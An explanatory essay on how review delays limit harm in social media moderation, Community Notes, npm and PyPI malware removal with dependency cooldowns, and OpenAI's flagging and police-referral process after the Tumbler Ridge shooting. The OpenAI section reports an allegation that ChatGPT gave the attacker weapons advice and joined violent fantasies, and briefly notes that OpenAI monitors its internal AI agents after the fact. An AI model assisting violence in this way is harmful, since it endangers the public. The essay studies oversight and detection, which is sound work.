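Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media*, measured how long platforms take to remove content. The DSA requires platforms to submit a record of each moderation decision to a public database. The researchers took the 2024 decisions in which platforms cited illegal content as the reason, and calculated the time from posting to removal. They left out X because its data looked suspicious.

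| Platform | Decisions | Estimated mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

Delays also varied widely within a platform. YouTube took an average of 12 days to act on hate speech and 276 days to act on copyright violations, which made up 92% of its decisions. TikTok took one day to act on content that endangered children and 54 days to act on fraud.

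To estimate what these delays cost, Truong and colleagues simulated a network of 10,006 accounts, with links taken from real Twitter followers. At each step, an account could write a post, share one from its feed or do nothing. Every illegal post had a fixed chance of removal per step, set to produce the chosen average delay, and a removed post vanished from every feed at once. They compared three outcomes with a simulation that had no removals:

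- prevalence, the average share of illegal posts in people's feeds
- impressions, the number of times that people saw an illegal post
- reach, the number of different people who saw at least one.

When removal took less than nine hours on average, it reduced prevalence, impressions and reach by 95% to 100%. When it took one day on average, it reduced impressions and reach by only about 60%. Truong and colleagues describe the effect as negligible beyond a couple of weeks, although some reduction in prevalence lasts until about 46 days. By this measure, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube removed illegal posts too late to make any real difference to how far they spread.

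For a delay of one day, the audit's model is more optimistic than Schneider and Rizoiu's. It gives a reduction of 60%, compared with 29% and 13% for the two hashtags. The audit's conclusion sounds much gloomier mainly because Truong and colleagues looked at delays of weeks and months, while Schneider and Rizoiu asked what a 24-hour deadline could achieve.

The models also treat delay differently. In the audit, one day is an average, so platforms remove more than a fifth of posts within six hours, which is when removal helps most. With random delays of this kind and a mean of *τ*, the half-life formula becomes

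average fraction prevented = 1 / (1 + 0.69 × *τ*/*h*).

When the half-life and the mean delay are both one day, this gives 59%, compared with 50% if every removal takes exactly one day. In the audit's model, all shared copies also disappear with the original, while in the other model each follow-up is a new post that stays up for its own 24 hours.

The models' estimates do differ for long delays. Schneider and Rizoiu's formula still gives a 17% reduction for #climatescam after a two-week delay, because under the formula 7% of a tweet's direct follow-ups come later than that. This is hard to believe when half of the follow-ups come within eight minutes, so the audit is probably the better guide to delays of weeks on X.

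The simulation may be a worse guide to YouTube, where people find old videos through search and recommendations. It is based on Twitter's network and leaves out recommendations from accounts that a user does not follow. With YouTube's half-life of 8.8 days and the average delay of 12 days for hate speech, the formula for random delays suggests that removal still prevents about half the harm.

The measured delays may also be unrepresentative. Platforms attribute more than 99% of their moderation decisions to their own rules, and the audit covers only those attributed to the law, which may be unusually slow.

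### Inferring human review from delay

Singh and colleagues used labeling delays to estimate how much of Bluesky's moderation involves people. They assumed that labels applied in large numbers within seconds were automated, and that labels that took hours or days involved substantial human review. The table compares the delays they measured in 2025 with Bluesky's account of who applied each label.

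| Label | Median delay | Middle half of delays | Bluesky's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | 5.5 seconds | 2.8 to 9.8 seconds | Mostly automated |
| Nudity | 8.1 seconds | 4.6 to 33.9 seconds | 18% by hand |
| Self-harm | 10.2 seconds | 5.7 to 19.0 seconds | 8% by hand |
| Takedown (removal) | 8.5 hours | 7.3 to 9.7 hours | No figure cited |
| Rude | 8.4 days | 1.4 to 15.7 days | By hand |
| Threat | 10.8 days | 3.6 to 20.5 days | By hand |
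| Sexual-figurative (art) | 10.8 days | 1.3 to 43.1 days | 0% by hand |
| Intolerant | 13.0 days | 4.0 to 47.0 days | By hand |

It is reasonable to infer that software handled millions of images within seconds of their appearance, since nobody could review them that fast. A long delay is weaker evidence of human review. A threat labelled after 10.8 days probably spent most of that time waiting for a user to report it or for a moderator to reach it in the queue. Software can also act late, for example when a company runs a new rule over old posts.

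The label for sexual art, for example, takes as long to apply as the label for threats, yet Bluesky reported that people applied none of the sexual art labels by hand in 2025. Singh and colleagues explain this by citing Bluesky's report for the previous year, where the company said that most of these labels came from appeals by artists whose work the software had misclassified. That is plausible, but it does not explain why the 2025 figure is zero.

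Takedowns are another doubtful case. Half of them came between 7.3 and 9.7 hours after posting, a narrow range for people working through a varied queue. The 210,516 posts with this label that the researchers prepared for a later analysis contained only 31,129 distinct posts. Many of the takedowns may therefore have been bulk removals of repeated spam, in which a person made one decision for thousands of copies or no decision at all.

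Missed posts contribute more to the harm that reaches users than slow labels do. Bluesky had labelled six of the 27 harmful posts in the random sample, or 22% (with a sample this small, anything from about 11% to 41% is plausible). Its software caught all six, out of ten posts of a kind that it handles. The other 17 were of a kind that Bluesky leaves to people. None of them had a label, and a faster queue would not have helped because nobody had put them in it.

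The researchers examined 36 harmful images that the software had let through. Of these, 22 had narrowly missed the threshold, scoring at least 0.55 in a relevant category. Bluesky's rules treat such images the same as ones that score almost zero. With a second, lower threshold, the software could send them to a moderator instead of waiting for a report.

### Deadlines and wrongful removal

Several governments have tried to speed up removal by law. Germany and Austria required platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours and other illegal posts within seven days. France passed a similar law, but its Constitutional Council struck it down in 2020, partly because the deadline left no time to wait for a judge's decision. The DSA requires platforms to act promptly but doesn't set a deadline in hours, although Schneider and Rizoiu describe 24 hours as its current limit.

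In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images shared without the subject's consent, and any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had to comply by 19 May 2026, according to the FTC (2026), the consumer protection agency that enforces this part of the Act. The FTC suggests that platforms give each request a number so that victims can follow its progress.

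A post on X usually gets nearly all its views within 48 hours. But views are a poor measure of this kind of harm, because the person in the picture may suffer for as long as anyone can find it. The duty to remove copies is also valuable, because most of the benefit in Schneider and Rizoiu's model comes from removing the posts that follow the first one.

All these deadlines start only when someone reports the post. Truong and colleagues point out that most platforms reported a median of under 24 hours from notice to action in 2024. Most of the weeks and months of delay in their audit must therefore have passed before anyone reported the post or the platform detected it. Better detection would shorten that period, but a stricter deadline would not.

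Critics worry that deadlines make platforms remove legal posts. A platform that may be fined for missing a deadline has a reason to remove anything doubtful, and its moderators have less time to check the context or local law. Truong and colleagues take this argument seriously but did not test it.

The available evidence that deadlines lead platforms to remove too much is indirect. A report by the Future of Free Speech project examined comments that disappeared from Facebook and YouTube in the summer of 2023. In Germany, which had a 24-hour deadline, 99.7% of the missing Facebook comments and 98.9% of the missing YouTube comments were legal. In France, where the deadline never took effect, the figures were 92.1% and 87.5%. Over-removal under deadline pressure would produce this pattern, but some users delete their own comments, a legal comment can still break a platform's rules, and Germans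 may have posted fewer illegal comments.

The researchers agreed with 90% of the kinds of labels that Bluesky applies in seconds and with 76% of the slower kinds, so the Bluesky results don't suggest that speed in itself causes errors either. But the slower labels cover harder questions, and the researchers often judged a reply without seeing the conversation around it. A platform could test the effect of speed directly by giving a random half of its reports a longer deadline and having a second team, with no time limit, re-check decisions from both halves.

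Truong and colleagues recommend removing only obvious cases immediately and showing doubtful posts to fewer people until a moderator decides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform cuts a post's views by 80% after one hour and decides after a day, and that the half-life is one day. If the post is harmful, this prevents 88% of the harm, compared with 50% if the platform does nothing until it decides. If the post is harmless, its author loses 38% of the audience, compared with 47% if the platform removes the post for the same period. Reducing visibility is therefore a good way to limit harm during a review, but it doesn't protect innocent authors much better than temporary removal does.

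### Notes that people must approve

Community Notes on X adds a correction to a misleading post instead of removing it. Volunteers propose short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears to the public only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful, which in practice takes at least ten ratings. This is an approval gate for the correction, so the misleading post keeps spreading while volunteers rate the note.

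Chuai and colleagues found that displayed notes appeared a median of 18.1 hours after the post, and that only about 10% of notes were ever displayed. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports that, for notes on health, the first note took a median of 10.4 hours to arrive and raters took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. Almost 88% of notes never received enough ratings for a verdict.

Chuai and colleagues compared posts that had a displayed note with similar posts that did not, and estimated that a note reduced later reposts by 62%. But the typical note appears after 18.1 hours, and with a half-life of about six hours, only 13% of a post's reposts are still to come by then. The note would therefore prevent about 8% of the post's total reposts.

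Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) measured the overall effect directly in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* and found a similar figure. They tracked 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023, of which 6,757 received a displayed note. For each post with a note, they built a comparison from posts that had spread in the same way until the note appeared but never had a displayed note. Notes reduced reposts after the note appeared by 46% and total reposts by 12%. The last column below shows the share of reposts still to come when the note appeared, which is the second reduction divided by the first.

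| Time from post to note | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction in all reposts | Reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |

Late notes do less mainly because most of the spread has already happened, although notes in the latest group also had a much weaker effect on the remaining reposts. The posts in the four groups may differ in other ways, so delay may not explain the whole difference. In the latest group, views grew 14% more after the note than in the comparison, and replies 27% more, perhaps because the note drew attention to posts that people had stopped looking at.

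Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes too. These notes go through the same human rating as any other, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran one such program for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI's notes scored higher on average.

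Even so, only 13% of the AI's notes reached the public, compared with 18% of the human ones. X showed posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so on posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first. The human notes received a median of 51 ratings and the AI's 22, and X's scoring formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. A late note therefore has less harm left to prevent and is also less likely to appear.

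X's own AI writer is faster. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that in June 2026 the AI writer wrote 52% of the notes that reached the public. When it and another writer both proposed a note on the same post, it was first 60% of the time. The number of notes displayed each day has grown by 86% since AI writers arrived.

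On 42% of posts with a displayed note, only AI had proposed notes. Miller and colleagues think human contributors saw the AI's note and felt no need to write their own. People may also be giving up writing notes because a program usually writes one first. The news site Indicator warns that a small group of hobbyists and researchers now has much of the influence, and that their programs' settings affect which topics and languages get notes.

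More drafts also mean more work for the volunteers who rate them. X limits how many notes an AI writer may submit based on how well its earlier notes did. X's own AI writer also withdraws a note after as few as three ratings if the note seems likely to fail. Its notes received only 22% of all ratings, which leaves volunteers more time for other notes, but it may withdraw some notes that later raters would have approved.

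Faster drafting can remove only part of the delay, because people still need time to rate and approve each note. With the median times for health notes and a half-life of about six hours, 14% of reposts are still to come when a note appears. Posts reach the broadest list that X offers to AI writers after a median of about three hours. If an AI drafted a note at that point and rating still took 7.2 hours, 32% of reposts would still be to come. If it drafted the note the moment the post appeared, the figure would rise only to 45%.

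## Software packages: waiting so that checks can finish

Developers who build on other people's code can often wait for checks to finish, unlike most social media users, who read posts within hours and can't wait for moderators. A program that works today will usually work next week without the latest update, so developers can refuse every new release until it is a few days old. If a release is harmful, someone may have found out by then.

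### How a package reaches a program

Programmers build much of their software from packages, pieces of code that others have written for common jobs such as fetching data from a website. They download packages from a registry, a public library that stores each version. npm is the main registry for the programming language JavaScript and PyPI is the main one for Python, and anyone can publish on either. Developers publish over 30,000 packages a day on npm, according to GitHub, the code-hosting company that owns it.

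The packages a project needs are its dependencies, and many have dependencies of their own. A package manager downloads them all, often choosing the newest suitable version unless the developer has fixed an exact one. Update bots such as GitHub's Dependabot also look for new versions and propose them to the project. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on Dependabot in which 56% of its update schedules were daily and other software automatically merged about 8% of Dependabot's proposals. A harmful version can therefore enter a project without anyone reading it.

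The greatest danger comes from packages that people already trust. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* reports on the software company Databricks' examination of about 5,400 malicious npm packages. Legitimate packages that attackers had taken over made up 7% of them but more than 99% of the recorded downloads. The download figure is probably too high, because Databricks used each package's monthly total, which includes downloads of harmless versions.

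### From a flag to a removal

At PyPI, a suspicious package takes the following path:

1. A security researcher, often one who runs a scanner over new uploads, reports the project. PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) introduced a button for this on each project's page. Before that, researchers sent an email.
2. An administrator examines the suspicious code and the history of the package and its owner. PyPI had four administrators when PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) came out.
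3. If the case needs more study, the administrator can quarantine the project. Users can then no longer easily install it, but PyPI deletes nothing.
4. The administrator removes the project or lifts the quarantine.

PyPI (2024) created the quarantine because removals are almost impossible to reverse and it had only one full-time security employee. Quarantine is easy to undo, so an administrator can act on weaker evidence and shorten the time users are exposed, even if the investigation takes as long as before. The security company Socket reports that malware once stayed on PyPI for months, but by 2024 it was disappearing within hours and often within minutes.

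Review capacity can still run out. ReversingLabs, another security company, reports that PyPI once closed to new users and projects for nearly 29 hours. PyPI's infrastructure director attributed the closure to "human capacity" over a weekend.

When npm receives a report, its staff confirm it, remove the package, leave a placeholder under its name and publish an advisory. npm also looks for malware itself. In April 2026, GitHub wrote that it scanned every version, that hundreds of new packages a day contained malicious code, and that a person confirmed each detection before GitHub acted. If software had acted alone, a 1% false alarm rate would have disrupted about 300 legitimate releases a day.

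Until recently, both registries relied on retrospective review, since users could install a package as soon as its author published it. In July 2026, GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced that npm would scan each package before anyone could install it. Depending on the result, npm releases the package, holds it for manual review or blocks it. The scan typically takes about five minutes, and 15 minutes or more at busy times.

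OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes scanning before publication but doubts that people can review hundreds of detections a day within five minutes, so it infers that software now blocks packages without a person's approval. That may be right, but five minutes is the typical delay for all packages, and the few that npm holds for review could wait much longer. The more serious criticism is that npm has not published the scan's catch rate or false alarm rate.

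Eight days after the announcement, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that self-spreading malware had infected more than 400 npm packages. This doesn't prove that the new scan failed, because npm had not given a start date for it.

### What AI scanners leave for people to sort

Researchers have also built AI package scanners that run outside the registry. *MalGuard* and a detector by Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues use machine learning, and a third system adds a language model. All three ran on real PyPI uploads, and people then checked the flagged packages.

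| Study | Packages scanned | Flags that people checked | Confirmed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MalGuard* (2025) | 64,348 | 144 | 113 (78%) |
| Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All* | 91,949 | About 172 | About 92 (53%) |
| *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (2026) | Over 20,000 | 32 | 19 (59%) |

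Montaruli and colleagues set their detector to a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which kept flags to about five a day, few enough for one or two administrators to handle. At 1%, the roughly 2,500 packages they scanned each day would have produced about 25 false alarms. PyPI started its own scanning pilot in 2020 and ended it two years later because there were too many false alarms.

The results don't show how many malicious packages the scanners missed, because nobody had a complete list to compare them with. Attackers can also disguise their code. In tests by Montaruli and colleagues, automatically disguised packages got past several existing detectors 87% of the time.

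A company can use a more sensitive setting than a registry because it has fewer packages to check. Montaruli and colleagues also tried their detector on 1,596 packages used by a large software company. Even with a target false alarm rate of 10%, the company's security team would have had 1.24 false alarms a day to review.

### The axios compromise

In March 2026, an attacker took over the npm account of a lead maintainer of axios, a package that programs use to exchange data over the internet. Axios gets more than 100 million downloads a week, according to VentureBeat, and about 174,000 other npm packages depend on it, according to Datadog. The attacker published two versions of axios that installed a second package containing malware.

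| Time (UTC) | Event | Time from the first harmful axios release |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March, 23:59 | The attacker publishes the harmful version of the second package | 22 minutes before |
| 31 March, about 00:05 | Socket's automated scanner flags it | About 16 minutes before |
| 00:21 | The attacker publishes the first harmful version of axios | – |
| 00:22 | First known infection | 89 seconds |
| About 00:45 | The security company Sophos first sees related activity among its customers | 24 minutes |
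| About 01:00 | The second harmful version appears, and people begin to report the problem | 39 minutes |
| By 03:15 | npm removes both versions | 2 hours 54 minutes |

The publication times come from Endor Labs, the first infection from VentureBeat, and the customer activity from Sophos' *axios npm package compromised to deploy malware*. Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that Socket's scanner took about six minutes, and Patch Day Alert's *Three hours was the good outcome* specifies that the scanner flagged the second package. The times of the first reports and the removal come from the axios project's timeline, as given in VPN Central's *Axios npm compromise pushed cross-platform malware through poisoned releases*, though Endor Labs puts the removal about half an hour later.

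At the average rate, users would download axios about 1.7 million times in 2 hours and 54 minutes. Many of those downloads would be older, harmless versions, so the number of computers at risk was much lower. The security company Huntress confirmed at least 135 compromised systems among its customers.

Faster detection would have made little difference. Socket's scanner had flagged the malware before the harmful axios versions existed, but Socket does not run npm and could not stop the release. More than three hours passed between its flag and the removal, and the first infection took only 89 seconds. The attacker also interfered with the review itself by deleting some of the reports users had posted on the project's page.

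npm has since added other waits that could interrupt such an attack. This attacker had changed the email address on the maintainer's account. Since June 2026, GitHub has prevented accounts that control important packages from publishing for 72 hours after such a change, which gives the real owner time to recover the account. Projects can also choose the approval gate in GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), where a maintainer must confirm their identity and approve each version before anyone can install it.

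### Refusing anything too new

Users can add their own wait by setting a dependency cooldown, which makes the package manager ignore any version younger than a set age, often seven days, and install an older one. Even a one-day cooldown would have kept out both harmful versions of axios.

The software developer William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in November 2025 by looking at ten past attacks. In eight of them, the harmful version was discovered or removed less than a week after it was published (Nesbitt, 2026, *package managers need to cool down*). A seven-day wait would have protected users from those eight, and a 14-day wait from all but one. The exception was a backdoor in the compression tool xz, which took five weeks to find.

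Ten attacks are a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, the share of attacks that a week's wait would stop could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. The ten were also well known, and such a list cannot include attacks that nobody has discovered.

Developers of package managers adopted the idea quickly. Nesbitt lists the following tools, among others:

| Tool | Purpose | Minimum age of a new version |
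|---|---|---|
| pnpm, Yarn, Bun and npm | Installing JavaScript packages | Users can set it; added between September 2025 and February 2026 |
| uv, pip and Poetry | Installing Python packages | Users can set it |
| Bundler | Installing Ruby packages | Users can set it; added in June 2026 |
| Dependabot | Proposing updates | Three days by default |
| Snyk | Proposing updates | 21 days, which users cannot change |
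| VS Code | Updating add-ons to a code editor | Two hours by default |

Few projects chose to wait when Dependabot made waiting optional. Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular projects that used the bot between July 2025 and April 2026, and 135 (9%) adopted a cooldown. Many did so after a security tool warned them that they had none. Seven days was by far the most common choice, perhaps because at least one such tool, zizmor, uses that as its threshold. One project misspelled the setting's name and so got no delay. Dependabot made three days the default in July 2026, which probably protects many more projects than the optional setting did.

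### If everybody waits

People who wait to install a new version benefit when others install it first and discover any problems. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that this makes other people unpaid testers. Waiting might also stop working if everyone did it, since a harmful version could sit unused for a week and then reach every project at once.

Supporters can reply that scanners examine new versions whether or not anyone installs them. npm's *Threats and Mitigations* says that the registry also runs packages to look for suspicious behaviour, so malware can sometimes be caught on a test machine before it infects a user. The axios case partly supports this reply, because a scanner flagged the malware before the first known infection. But we don't know how soon npm would have acted without reports from users.

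Some problems appear only in ordinary use. The xz backdoor was discovered because a system ran more slowly than expected, and it might have stayed hidden longer if fewer people had installed it. Projects can reduce this risk by waiting different lengths of time. If some wait three days and others seven or 21, the first group can discover a problem before the rest are exposed, although the first group may still be harmed.

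Paterson would rather have the registry hold new uploads in a queue, so that everyone gets the same protection without changing a setting. The community-run Ruby package server gem.coop offers a similar delay to users who choose a special address, where new releases appear after 48 hours.

### Code that stays hidden for years

A week's wait only helps if someone finds the problem within that week. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages from a campaign that began in August 2023. *CHASE* (2026) cites a package that stole passwords and keys for Amazon's cloud service. It stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times.

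These packages reached relatively few people. Axios gets 40,000 downloads in about four minutes. If most of the harm comes from popular packages that attackers take over for a few hours, a cooldown can prevent much of that harm even if it misses many malicious packages.

Attackers may adapt to cooldowns, however, for example by publishing code that does nothing harmful until the usual wait is over. The blogger insanitybit (2025) argues in *on dependency cooldowns* that we can't judge from past attacks how well cooldowns would work once they were common, because those attackers expected their targets to update quickly.

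This would be easier with a package the attacker owns than with a stolen one. The real maintainer of a popular package may notice an unauthorised release within hours, and scanners have the whole week to examine its code. A cooldown therefore makes the most damaging kind of attack harder, even for someone who plans for it. Still, insanitybit makes a good case for also limiting what a package can do during installation, such as reading passwords or contacting outside servers, because those limits work even if nobody detects the attack.

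### Fixes that cannot wait

A new version may contain the repair for a dangerous flaw. While users wait for it, attackers can exploit the old version, as Willison (2025) points out in a post about Woodruff's proposal. If the damage would be similar either way, waiting makes sense when

chance that the new version is malicious and someone discovers this during the wait > chance that an attacker exploits the old version during the wait.

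The chance on the right is often close to zero for a routine update, but for an urgent security fix it may be much larger than the chance on the left.

Waiting is risky when an update fixes a security flaw. Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used Java package Log4j, could let attackers take control of a server. It became public on 9 December 2021, and attackers were exploiting it widely within days. Log4j's developers released a fixed version that same week, but a project that waited seven days to install it would have stayed vulnerable through the first wave of attacks.

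The first fix was also incomplete. The developers released another on 13 December, which a seven-day wait would have delayed until 20 December. Quebec's government considered the danger urgent enough to take almost 4,000 websites offline while staff checked which were vulnerable.

Most cooldowns therefore have exceptions. Dependabot proposes security updates immediately, and Hex, the package manager for the language Elixir, lifts the wait if the version in use has a known security problem. These exceptions work only when someone has published a warning about the old version.

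They also create a way around the cooldown. insanitybit suggests that an attacker could arrange a security warning about an older version so that people hurry to install the malicious one. A company could have an engineer examine each update that skips the wait, which is much less work than examining every update.

### Review before release

Nesbitt contrasts npm and PyPI with Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora, where maintainers prepare new versions of other people's software before they reach users. On Debian, a new version first goes to an "unstable" edition, where it normally spends two to ten days before it can move to the next edition. Adding a cooldown for users would delay security fixes further, for less benefit.

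This review can fail too. Compromised versions of xz reached Debian's unstable and testing editions, but not its stable edition, before anyone discovered the backdoor.

Apple reviews apps and updates before they appear in its App Store. It reports reviewing more than 7.7 million submissions in 2024 and rejecting more than 1.9 million, about one in four. The total comes to roughly 21,000 submissions a day, not far below npm's 30,000 packages, so a company that can pay for prior review can do it on this scale. Apple also rejects apps for faults such as crashes and misleading descriptions, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how much malware the review catches.

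Harmful apps still get through. In February 2025, the security company Kaspersky reported finding App Store apps with a component that searched users' photos for cryptocurrency wallet recovery phrases. Kaspersky could not tell whether the developers had included the component deliberately or were themselves victims of a compromised dependency.

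## OpenAI: flags that reach a person after the event

A chatbot has to answer while its user waits, so its replies can't be held for review the way a registry can hold a new package until a check finishes. OpenAI therefore relies partly on asynchronous escalation, in which staff examine flagged conversations later. It also monitors the AI agents that work inside the company, and people again step in only after software has raised a flag.

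OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT accounts came under scrutiny in February 2026, after a mass shooting by someone whose account the company had banned about eight months earlier.

### The account OpenAI banned

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. An automated system detected the account, and reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. The company banned the account in June 2025 but did not refer the case, because it had seen no credible and imminent planning that met its threshold. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) adds that the chats described gun violence and that staff debated whether to contact the Canadian police.

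On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. She then killed five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. When the attacker's name became public, the company discovered she had used a second ChatGPT account and told the police about that one too.

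Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's critical account of the case, quotes the referral threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* describes a similar public rule, under which a reviewer can contact the police if a user poses an imminent threat to others. The threshold Edelson quotes required a risk to be both credible, which concerns whether the person intends harm, and imminent, which concerns how soon they might act. Someone who intended harm but had not chosen a date could fail the second condition.

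| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | After an automated flag and a human review, OpenAI bans the account and does not alert the police |
| 10 February 2026 | The user carries out the attack |
| 24 February | Canadian ministers meet OpenAI |
| 26 February | OpenAI sends its letter promising changes |
| 28 April | OpenAI publishes a description of its review process |
| 29 April | Families of victims sue OpenAI |
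| 2 September | Lawyers file thirty more lawsuits on behalf of victims |
| September | British Columbia sues OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman |
| 30 October | OpenAI announces a community safety report and new protections for teenagers |

### What changed, and who wants more

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for reviewers to see a risk of imminent violence. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025. It also promised Canadian police a direct contact, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which its software flags violent activity.

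OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process as it stood in April. Classifiers, reasoning models and lists of known harmful material flag accounts or conversations. Trained reviewers read each flagged item with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. The company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal a ban.

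These changes have not satisfied Canadian authorities. Altman apologised for not alerting the police, but David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW. In September 2026, the province's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). The federal government said that a new report on the attacker's conversations raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026).

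The families and the province argue in court that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting. The province also alleges that the safety team recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders, including Altman, overruled it. No court has ruled on that allegation. O'Leary's letter describes a review that reached a conclusion and doesn't mention any disagreement among staff.

Privacy is the main argument against referring more people. A referral gives the police a private conversation, often when nobody has committed a crime, and people tell a chatbot things they would not say in public. Edelson reports OpenAI's argument that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. Troubled users who know the company may call the police could also stop mentioning violent thoughts, which would remove the warning signs the process depends on. These concerns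 are a reason to set the threshold carefully, but they are a much weaker defence of the June 2025 decision, since OpenAI now says it would refer that account.

### Flag, queue, judgement and action

Asynchronous escalation can fail at four points. The software may not flag the item, the flag may wait too long in the queue, the reviewer may misjudge it, or the reviewer may judge it correctly but take an action that doesn't prevent the harm.

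OpenAI's software flagged the attacker's first account but apparently missed the second, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name was public, even though it already had a system for detecting banned users who return. The record doesn't show how much that mattered. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a media report alleging that ChatGPT gave the attacker advice on weapons accessories and took part in violent fantasies in the months before the shooting. If those chats took place on the second account, the software missed a warning much closer to the attack.

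There is no sign that a queue caused the failure. O'Leary doesn't give the date of the flag, but the ban came about eight months before the attack, so a delay of days or even weeks would have left time to alert the police. On social media, an eight-month delay would defeat almost any attempt to limit harm, but here none of the harm had happened when the reviewers made their decision.

The evidence points most strongly to a failure of human judgement, or of the rule that guided it. Reviewers examined the account, considered a referral and decided against it. OpenAI's later change suggests that the rule was too narrow, because the company now reaches the opposite conclusion about the same account. If the province's allegation is true, the reviewers recognised the danger and the executives who overruled them were at fault. In that case, loosening the written threshold would do little unless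 it also stopped executives from making the final decision.

The action also fell short. A ban closes an account but has no direct effect on what its user does elsewhere, and this user had a second account. It can also make the person harder to watch, because any later warning signs will appear on another account or another service. The relation used for other kinds of review therefore needs a third factor here:

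harm avoided = chance that the check catches the case × share of its harm still to come × chance that the response prevents that harm.

The second factor was one, and the third was close to zero for a ban alone.

The chance of preventing the attack would have been higher with a referral to police, but nobody knows by how much. Police had already been to the family's home several times over mental health problems, and had seized firearms there that they later returned to their lawful owner. A report from OpenAI might have led them to look at the case again, or they might only have added it to a long file. In their complaint against an alleged accomplice, US prosecutors date the messages about preparing the attack from November 2025. The chats that reviewers read in June may therefore have contained no definite plan. That makes their decision easier to understand, but it also shows the problem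 with waiting for an imminent threat, because OpenAI had closed the account it was watching by the time one appeared.

OpenAI could perhaps have caught its own mistake. O'Leary dates the work on the referral criteria to "several months" before the letter, so it began before the attack. A company that loosens its criteria can apply the new ones to closed cases, but O'Leary doesn't mention such a review in the letter. If the new criteria were in use by the end of 2025, reopening old bans for violent activity might have led to a referral in time.

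### What a lower threshold costs

A lower threshold looks obviously right in hindsight because we know what this user did and almost nothing about the other users who wrote similar things and harmed nobody. Real attackers are very rare even among flagged users, so the problem of low base rates is extreme here.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers examine 100,000 flagged accounts a year, 20 of which belong to people who will carry out an attack unless someone stops them. Under a strict threshold, the reviewers refer 40% of the real threats and 0.1% of everyone else. Under a looser one, they refer 80% of the real threats and 2% of everyone else. In the last column, every case that meets the looser threshold also gets a deeper investigation, which wrongly dismisses two of the real threats and correctly dismisses 90% of the others.

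| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold | Looser threshold, then deeper investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats referred, out of 20 | 8 | 16 | 14 |
| Mistaken referrals | 100 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Referrals that are real | 1 in 14 | 1 in 126 | 1 in 15 |

Loosening the threshold doubles the number of real threats that reach the police and multiplies the mistaken referrals by 20. Each additional real threat comes with about 240 additional mistaken referrals. If the police prevent a quarter of the attacks they hear about, the looser threshold prevents two more attacks a year, with 950 additional mistaken referrals for each attack prevented.

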